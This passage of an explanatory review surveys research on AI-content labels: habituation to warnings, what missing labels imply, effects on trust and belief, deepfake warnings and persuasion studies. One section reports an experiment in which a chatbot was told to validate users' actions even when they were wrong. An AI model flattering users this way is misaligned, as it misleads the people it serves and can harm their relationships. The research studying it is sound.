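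### Labels that people stop responding to

Habituation is a declining response to something that keeps recurring, and it can begin almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared.

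The best evidence on longer periods comes from two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 in four versions that differed in colour, symbol or movement. The average number of fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

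The second experiment measured behavior over three weeks, as 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones using an app store that the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, students who always saw the warning in the same form rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

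These students had seen and understood the warning. It appeared before every installation, they had passed a quiz on which permissions were dangerous, and after the three weeks they still rated those permissions as highly worrying. But habituation may not explain the whole decline, because some students may have grown bored with the task or noticed that the dangerous apps they had installed did no harm. Both groups did the same task, so the 21-point gap between them is the strongest evidence that people heed a warning less when it always looks the same.

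Even so, people go on heeding some warnings. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users during ordinary browsing in 2013. Each warning covered the whole page, but users could click through to the site. They did so for 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which confirms the site's identity, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

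False alarms may explain part of this difference. The warnings about malicious software were nearly always right, while many certificate warnings resulted from a harmless mistake in the site's setup. Chrome's users were also most likely to click through the most common certificate error, which accounted for 56% of certificate warnings and was clicked through 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57% of the time and took longer to decide. Akhawe and Felt interpret this pattern as fatigue, but they pooled all users' data, so they could not show that any one person's response changed. The rate for the most common error may also be high because some people met it repeatedly on a site they knew to be safe.

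If false alarms have a similar effect on AI labels, labeling lightly retouched photographs will make later labels easier to ignore.

### Notices that appear almost everywhere

Since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, most popular European websites have shown visitors a notice about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise and track people. In "(Un)informed Consent" (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied this notice on a German website in experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. People were more likely to respond when the notice appeared in the lower left part of the screen, and their choices depended heavily on which option the design steered them toward. The experiments show that many people give a familiar notice little thought, but they don't show that repetition is the reason, because they compared designs rather than how people's responses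 changed over repeated visits.

California's Proposition 65 (1986) requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings appear on furniture and in parking garages. *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) describes one on natural soap products, alongside an organic certification and a "cruelty free" bunny. The investigation concluded that so many warnings had left shoppers "over-warned, under-informed and potentially unprotected", because they could not tell a high risk from a low one by the label.

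Almost 30 years after Proposition 65 passed, the state agency in charge had only anecdotal evidence of how well its warnings informed the public. It commissioned UC Davis Extension Collaboration Center's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015), a survey of 1,527 people in the waiting areas of motor vehicle offices. More than three-quarters found a proposed new warning more helpful than the old one, and 66% preferred a version that named the chemicals. But people who compare two warnings side by side are already paying attention, so the survey can't show whether a shopper would notice either one.

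Measuring whether shoppers notice the warnings may also miss part of the law's effect. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* describes research suggesting that the warning requirement has influenced companies more than consumers.

### The missing evidence on AI labels

No published study appears to have tracked how the same people respond to AI labels over weeks or months. The face experiment by Mitrevska and colleagues took a single session of about 45 minutes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists its one-off exposure as a limitation and notes that repeated labels might affect people differently. Claims about AI label fatigue are therefore inferred from studies of other kinds of warning.

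It is reasonable to infer that people tire of AI labels as they do of security warnings, but the effect could be weaker or stronger. A security warning interrupts people and requires a decision, so it gets a lot of attention at first, which can then decline. A small AI label may get so little attention from the start that fatigue hardly matters. But fatigue could also be stronger, because a heavy user of social media might scroll past more AI labels in a day than the students saw warnings in a week, and ignoring a label usually has no visible consequence.

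Researchers could run a first test in one sitting by showing people a long feed with many labelled posts. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that the pattern of habituation to warnings held across a working week and concluded that single-session studies are a valid substitute for longer ones.

### What a label tells people as AI content spreads

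Even a viewer who never tires of labels will learn less from each one as AI content becomes more common. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the amount a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed, and less likely events carry more information. Suppose that a share p of all content is AI-made, that all of it has a label and that nothing else does. For a viewer who knows p, the information in a label is then

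information = log₂(1/p)

| Share of content that is AI-made | Information in a label | Information in a missing label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |

Labels become less informative as AI makes more of the content people see. When AI makes 10% of content, viewers have little reason to expect that a particular item is AI-made, but at 90% a label mostly confirms what they would have assumed anyway. People who ignore labels in the second case may be using their attention sensibly, and changing the labels' colour or size would not make them more informative.

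By then, people can learn more from a missing label than from a label, but only if labelling is nearly perfect. Suppose that AI makes 90 of every 100 posts and that 60% of those get a label, close to the 61% of test uploads that platforms labelled in the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Of the 46 posts without a label, 36 are AI-made and ten are real. An unlabelled post therefore has only a 22% chance of being real, compared with 100% under perfect labelling.

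The formula also leaves out how useful the information is. For example, a label on a video of a talking cat may be rare but still give viewers no information they need.

### Fewer labels, stronger labels or marks on real content

One remedy is to reserve visible labels for deceptive or risky content. Of the 500 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, 35% would have had a label if all AI content were labelled, and 15% if only deepfakes were. By the formula above, each label would then have carried 2.7 bits of information instead of 1.5. The sample came from keyword searches, so the shares across a whole platform would differ.

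The drawback of selective labelling is that somebody has to judge what could deceive, far faster and on a far larger scale than the trained coders in that audit, who disagreed about one post in six. It also goes against what people say they want. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which users preferred labels on all AI content, and 82% of Canadians in an earlier Dais survey wanted platforms to label synthetic media. Viewers who expect every AI image to have a label could mistake an unlabelled AI illustration for a photograph.

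Stronger designs have different drawbacks. Lockhart and Tessono favour covering AI content until the user chooses to see it, which no platform did when they wrote. Covering every AI-assisted cartoon would annoy viewers and drive much of the audience away, giving creators more reason to hide their use of AI. People might also learn to dismiss the cover without reading it, as many Chrome users seem to have done with certificate warnings.

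A warning may not need to be large if its message is clear. Lockhart and Tessono describe an experiment in which Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2024) showed 1,500 people false claims about the war in Ukraine in a simulated Facebook feed. A footnote warning and a blur over the post both reduced engagement, with no significant difference between them. Those warnings were about false claims, so the result may not apply to a footnote that only discloses the use of AI.

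Platforms could also vary a label's appearance, which slowed the decline among the students in the app experiment. But people recognise a label partly because it always looks the same, and the EU's common icons rely on that. A platform could keep the icon and words constant while changing the background colour or adding a brief movement, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI labels over time.

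The remaining option is to mark authentic content, and Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labelling human-made content alongside AI content. If 90% of content were AI-made, a reliable mark on the other 10% would carry 3.3 bits of information. Such marks would be less informative where most content is still real, and their absence would cast doubt on honest people whose cameras can't produce them. The category is also hard to define. Participants in LeeYouk's interviews worried that "human-made" would be ambiguous and that people would claim it strategically.

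## Whether labels make trust more accurate

A viewer who notices and understands an AI label still has to decide whether to believe the post. The label shows whether AI made the content, but viewers often care more about whether the claim is true.

If people's trust is well calibrated, about 80% of the posts they consider 80% likely to be true are true. The same test applies to their beliefs about whether AI made a post. A label can make those beliefs more accurate and their beliefs about the post's truth less accurate.

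### What people conclude about origin

Labels help people identify AI-generated content, which they often can't recognize by looking. Mitrevska and colleagues cite a study by Nightingale and Farid in which participants distinguished AI-generated faces from photographs no better than chance, and training helped very little.

Most people also believe labels about origin. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images, in which a label made participants think humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. An accurate label therefore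 improves beliefs about origin, but a wrong one can mislead people who can't check it.

### General distrust and better discrimination

If people believe a false post less after seeing a label, they may be better at telling true posts from false ones, or they may just be more suspicious of everything with a label. Suppose people see equal numbers of true and false posts, and without labels they believe 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The table shows how labels could change these percentages.

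| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Labels cause general distrust | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Labels improve discrimination | 70% | 25% | 72.5% | 1.20 |

Sensitivity is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning toward one answer. If H is the share of true posts that people believe and F is the share of false posts that they believe, then

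d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A person who can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. General distrust lowers H and F together, so people fall for fewer false posts but reject just as many more true ones.

The evidence suggests that people already tend to be too sceptical rather than too trusting, so general distrust probably wouldn't improve calibration. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in which participants leaned toward calling claims false, with or without labels. It cites an analysis by Pfänder and Altay of 67 earlier papers, which found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. It also cites two studies of deepfake videos in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and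 fake videos, because they couldn't tell which were which.

### Belief in labelled content

To show whether a label helps people tell true content from false or just makes them more distrustful, an experiment must include both kinds of content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) did this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The label therefore caused general distrust, but only mildly. Labelling a headline "false" had three times the effect.

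Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* provides the best evidence that a whole population reacts this way. Most such experiments recruit people who volunteer for online surveys, but this one drew a random sample of 3,861 British adults from a panel built on postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income in the style of the BBC News website. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. They rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. The label did not make them more worried about online misinformation in general. The study did not compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether the label made readers' trust more accurate.

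In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested image labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. They then did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed the post's claim. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' answers varied.

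In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". Only the difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant. The second experiment combined wording about how the image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". The label with both the AI disclosure and the warning reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Both parts contributed to this reduction, and neither increased the other's effect.

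Participants also rated how much the labels helped them judge whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-generated" 0.21 standard deviations more helpful than "misleading", although only "misleading" is a warning about truth. Many people apparently treat a label about where content came from as information about whether it is true. This did no harm in the study because every post was misleading, so believing the posts less was always an improvement. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that much AI content is harmless, so the effect of labels on it needs separate research.

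The difference between the two wordings mattered even less to German participants. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by about nine points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations, and a "misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general warning and don't think much about its wording.

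How people react to an AI label may depend on what else they think they are seeing. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people, as the work of either an AI or a human. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect.

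Later results are compatible with the Replicant Effect but don't directly confirm it. The German participants saw a mixture and reacted about twice as strongly to an "AI-generated" label as the Americans in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, who saw a single post. But the two studies also differed in country, year, images and the question they asked. The British participants saw only one article but still trusted it less when it was labeled. They may have compared it in their minds with human-written news, since most readers in 2024 probably assumed that people wrote most of the news. If the Replicant Effect holds for social media, labels will reduce trust in honest creators most when AI content and human work appear side by side, as they do now.

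Some experiments have found no effect on perceived accuracy. The labels in Gallegos and colleagues' study did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the policy messages were, and those in *It Works When It Works* did not change whether people thought political images were truthful. Chance may explain part of the disagreement between studies, because the effects are small. If a label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups of 530 people, each about a third of Gallegos and colleagues' sample, would miss the effect more than a third of the time.

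### True and false claims side by side

The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is the most direct test of whether AI labels on images help people tell true claims from false ones. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the US and the EU judged the same 24 simulated social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. A third group saw incorrect labelling on a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

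The researchers considered three ways that people might respond to labels. People might think harder about every post, or only about labelled posts, and either reaction should improve their judgement. Or they might simply assume that labelled posts are false and unlabelled posts are true. A focus group participant had praised labels for roughly this reason: "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not".

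The survey results are mostly consistent with people treating a label as a verdict on whether the claim is true. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels were worse at recognising true claims with AI images, and they believed more of the false claims with human-made images. Their judgement of true claims with human-made images did not change reliably.

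Labels made some judgements more accurate and others less accurate, by about as much. The coefficients of the published statistical model imply that labels raised the odds of a correct judgement by about a quarter for false claims with AI images, but lowered them by about a fifth for true claims with AI images and by about a seventh for false claims with human-made images.

Overall, sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At those levels, a person with no leaning toward belief or disbelief would judge 59% of posts correctly without labels and 58% with them. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that labels make people worse at telling true from false, and stronger evidence that labels did not make them noticeably better.

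The experiment's design partly determined this outcome. Exactly half of the claims were true among both the AI images and the human-made ones, so a label carried no information about truth, and judging claims by it could not improve accuracy on average. Disbelieving claims with labelled images would improve people's judgement in a feed where AI images accompanied false claims much more often than photographs did. In text, a label can be evidence of unreliability, since the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues classed as AI-generated contained false or unsupported claims far more often than the human-written ones.

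The true claims with AI images were also somewhat artificial, because the researchers could not find enough real examples. They took AI images that had illustrated false claims and rewrote the captions to make them true. They suggest that participants may have seen no good reason for a genuine news story to have an AI-generated picture. People may become less suspicious of this combination if it becomes common.

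*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts, even when the posts' claims were true. This supports Altay and Gilardi's earlier finding on headlines and extends it to images.

The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a smaller experiment on science communication, with just over 400 participants. In it, an AI label made correct scientific information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. The increase for misinformation conflicts with the larger studies, in which labels reduced belief in false claims, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

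### Implied authenticity

Labels can also affect belief in posts that don't have one. Pennycook and colleagues showed this in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. Participants believed the headlines with warnings less, but they believed the others slightly more. A headline without a warning could be one that nobody had checked or one that had passed a check, and some participants apparently assumed it had passed. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect.

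In Pawelczyk and colleagues' first experiment, a warning on a headline reduced belief in it by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, while seeing warnings on other headlines raised belief in unmarked ones by 1.1 points (the implied truth effect). Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects by roughly the same proportion. When the researchers also labeled some headlines "verified", the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because people no longer took a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check.

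The corresponding inference about AI labels, that an unlabelled image is authentic, is called implied authenticity. The German experiment was designed mainly to test it. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. These participants rated the unlabelled images 1.9 points more authentic, on a 100-point scale, than participants who saw no labels. This was about a fifth of the labels' effect on the images that had them. The plausible range, from 0.6 to 3.1 points, excludes zero but includes some very small effects.

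Results elsewhere are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, whereas Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. *It Works When It Works* found an average effect near zero and attributed this to two offsetting reactions. Labelled images led participants to infer that later unlabelled images were more authentic, but also made them more sceptical in general. Trust may still be poorly calibrated, because if the two reactions are strongest in different people, some viewers will trust unlabelled images too much and others too little.

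### What a missing label should tell people

Some increase in trust is reasonable, because an unlabelled post really is less likely to be AI-made than a post chosen at random. To work out how much less likely, let π be the share of posts that are AI-made and c the coverage, the share of those posts that have a label. If no real post has a label by mistake, a share πc of all posts has one and 1 − πc does not. The unlabelled posts include π(1 − c) that are AI-made, so

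P(AI | no label) = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

Suppose that AI makes 30% of posts. If platforms label 33% of them, which is the coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for deepfakes on risky subjects, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is

0.3 × 0.67 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.33) = 0.201 / 0.901 = 0.22

A missing label therefore lowers the chance only from 30% to 22%. At 90% coverage, it would lower the chance to 4%. The table shows how the chance depends on both quantities. Its middle coverage value is 61%, the share of test uploads that platforms labelled in the same audit.

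| Share of posts that are AI-made | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made, 33% coverage | 61% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 9% |

A few false labels would hardly change these figures. If 2% of real posts had a label by mistake, the 22% figure would rise by less than half a percentage point.

In the German experiment, half of the images were AI-made and half of those were labelled, so an unlabelled image had a 33% chance (0.25 / 0.75) of being AI-made, compared with 50% for all the images. As a rough benchmark, a participant who knew this mix and had no other clues should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. Actual ratings rose by only 1.9 points.

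Participants did not know the mix of images, and their ratings were not stated as probabilities. The pictures also contained clues, and someone already sure that a photograph is real has little room to become surer. Even so, nothing in the result suggests that participants overreacted to missing labels. Ratings also rose more for real photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points). If that difference is real, the labels slightly improved participants' ability to tell the two apart, but the study was too small to confirm the difference.

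Implied authenticity misleads people who overestimate how much AI content platforms label. A viewer who assumes that platforms label 90% of AI content will estimate a 4% chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made when the actual chance is 22%. People can also correctly conclude that an image is human-made but wrongly infer that the claim accompanying it is true. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' group with correct labels, every unlabelled image was human-made, but half of the claims accompanying those images were false, so the absence of a label did not help people judge whether a claim was true.

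The formula also treats all AI content as equally likely to be labelled, although selective disclosure makes deceptive posts less likely to be. Suppose that ten of every 100 AI posts are deceptive, and that 15% of these are labelled, compared with 65% of the harmless ones. On average, 1.5 of the 60 labelled posts would then be deceptive (2.5%), compared with 8.5 of the 40 unlabelled posts (21%). Viewers who take a label as a sign of deception would therefore trust the unlabelled AI posts more, even though these are more likely to be deceptive.

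### Telling people that labels are incomplete

Platforms could warn users that many AI posts have no label, but the evidence on such warnings is discouraging. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

Suspicion of the labels doesn't seem to be enough to make trust accurate either. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 67% of participants who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed an unlabelled AI image, although there were none. In the group where some labels really were missing, 72% thought so. The question may have prompted people to say yes, but the similar answers suggest that few could tell when the labelling had failed. Participants in both groups still let labels guide their judgement, and labels did not affect how confident they were.

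Explaining AI to readers may reduce excessive distrust of labelled content. Before reading the article on basic income, half of the British participants read a short neutral text about generative AI and its use in journalism. This weakened the label's effect, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the text and by about 0.08 among those who had. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. It may therefore have made readers less wary without making them better at recognising an inaccurate article.

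Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that a label indicates AI origin, not misinformation. They also call for research into whether such education prevents the side effects they found, and into how people respond when they know the risk of a labelling error. Giving users a number might work better than a general caution, because to interpret a missing label they would need the coverage, which they cannot estimate, as well as the share of AI content and the formula. A platform could do the calculation and tell users, for instance, that about one in five unlabelled posts is AI-made. It would need separate figures for different kinds of content, since coverage and the share of AI content both vary greatly between a search for war footage and a feed of family photographs.

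More detailed disclosure may help people distinguish how a post was made from whether it is true. In LeeYouk's trial, 15 viewers assessed posts about a military conflict using creators' accounts of how they had used AI. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, since a creator can openly disclose having invented a scene. But the viewers were asked to examine nine posts closely, and few people study a feed that carefully.

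Platforms could also mark some authentic content, following the logic of Pennycook and colleagues' "verified" label. YouTube already adds a "captured with a camera" notice to some videos with suitable Content Credentials. Such a notice would make a missing AI label less reassuring, because viewers could see that an unlabelled video also lacked the camera notice. However, the notice covers only how the video was made, so people could mistake it for a guarantee of truth, just as they mistake an AI label for a sign of falsehood.

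### From surveys to real feeds

These experiments probably overstate how much labels change belief in labelled posts during ordinary browsing. Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study saw only one post, with a small banner beneath the image, and some still said they missed the label at first. In a crowded feed, more people would miss it, which may be why Lockhart and Tessono's small notices had no significant effect on belief.

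The researchers also told participants what to pay attention to. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants to identify false claims, and the German participants had to judge after every picture whether the event had happened. Someone scrolling for entertainment may never consider either question. But people who spend only a few seconds on a post have more reason to use the label as a shortcut. Labels could therefore matter to fewer people during ordinary browsing than in the surveys, but those people could rely on them more.

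In both Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey and the German experiment, researchers also removed much of the other information that people normally use, blurring account names and leaving out counts of likes and comments. This isolates the effect of the label, but a viewer who recognises a trusted newspaper or a known hoaxer may give the label much less weight.

The mix of content was unrealistic too. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, while half of the images in the other two experiments were AI-generated. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose at random which AI images to label, whereas on a real platform labeling depends partly on the maker's honesty and choice of tool. A ten-minute survey can't measure whether people who use a platform for months learn from such patterns, or from seeing labels on lightly retouched photographs, that its labels are a poor guide to deception.

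Finally, the participants were younger than the people who may need labels most. The German sample had an average age of 31, and only 2% were 55 or older. Participants tended to rate the AI images about two points more authentic on the 100-point scale for every additional ten years of age. The labels' effect did not vary clearly with age, but the study included too few older people to show whether labels would help them.

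## Whether labels change what people do

Someone who learns from a label that a video is synthetic may still share it because it is funny, or think worse of the politician it shows. People can also follow a chatbot's advice even after a warning makes them trust it less. Experiments with fake confessions, political arguments and flattering chatbots have found this gap between what people believe and what they do.

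### Fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning cancels a deepfake's influence. They made new videos so that participants could not have seen them before. The first two experiments had 175 and 275 participants, recruited in the United States. In the deepfake, a fictional local official called John Carter seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a real recording in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

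| What participants saw in the second experiment | Average guilt rating | Share who judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Recording with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. With the specific warning, the deepfake still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. These figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

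The deepfakes still influenced many people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the participants who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake. Of these, 54% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12% of the control group. The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of the 30 people who saw the warning and accepted that this video was fake still believed the confession.

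Some of this may be reasonable. The researchers grouped "maybe" answers with firmer ones, and someone only fairly sure that a video is fake has reason to give it some weight. Participants may also have judged Carter as they would a character in a film, whose confession counts within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it.

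A larger follow-up found the same pattern with a different kind of deepfake. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in the UK with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning stayed on the screen for at least five seconds and also said that the content was "likely to be false". It reduced the video's influence, but participants who saw the warning still thought the politician was guiltier than participants who saw no video did.

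In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even with this information and the warning, the deepfake still had about half the influence it had when participants were told the witness was a respected doctor and were given no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation left a gap in the story, because participants had no other suspect. If they are right, a label would work better alongside a true account of what happened.

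*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which deepfakes reduced support for the real politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

### Persuasive arguments

An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a viewer who knows that a confession is fake should ignore it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write messages supporting four policies that most people had no firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They corrected the factual errors, then asked participants to rate their support for one policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message about it.

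The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Support differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96. The label therefore probably removed no more than about 18% of the average effect. It also did not significantly change people's willingness to share the message.

The label in this experiment was unusually flattering, since it credited "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". A plain "AI-generated" notice might have reduced persuasion more. Of the people who saw no label, 31% already assumed AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by a message labelled as AI-written than by one labelled as human-written.

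Other studies have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author rather than a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label also made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments offset part of the loss. The results may conflict partly because some researchers ask people to rate an argument and others measure whether it changes their minds. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political content don't reliably predict how much it persuades them.

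People resist persuasion more when they have a specific reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the other political party. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

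Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28% smaller. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more. Because the chatbot was correcting mistakes, the warning left them less well informed than people who saw no warning. A label that makes people resist AI content therefore helps only if the content is wrong.

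### Chatbots that flatter their users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels protect people from it. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. For the others, a banner above the chat carried one of three messages throughout the conversation:

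- a plain disclosure that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being

The plain disclosure had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning significantly changed how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

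The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but each warning could plausibly have had an effect of up to about 0.2 on participants' belief that they were in the right. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer for willingness to repair the relationship, which the longest warning could plausibly have raised by no more than 0.09.

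Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that they themselves are susceptible. Participants had just described their own dispute to the chatbot, and a generic banner could not show which of the chatbot's replies were flattery.

All of these studies asked people for their judgements or intentions. An experiment by Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring behavior. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made them lie more, and knowing that AI had written the advice made no significant difference.

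### What people say they would share

Labels that warn of harm seem to discourage sharing more than labels that only disclose AI origin. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to share, like or comment on a post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, labels reading "manipulated", "false" and "artificial" reduced participants' stated willingness to share and like the post. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post, but it reduced willingness to share by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

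The second experiment gave weaker support for this distinction. The "AI-generated" label again had no significant effect on sharing, but the other labels had smaller effects than in the first experiment, and many were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. For text, however, Altay and Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made people less willing to share news headlines, including true ones.

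People may share images for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A picture of a pope in a fashionable coat is just as funny when everyone knows it is fake. It does no harm if people keep sharing that picture despite an origin label, but the same label may also fail to slow the spread of a forged news photograph.

Stated intentions are weak evidence of either outcome. Participants in these surveys knew that nobody would see what they shared. In a real feed, they might share a post without thinking about the label, or hold back because their friends would notice the label.

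### What people do on platforms

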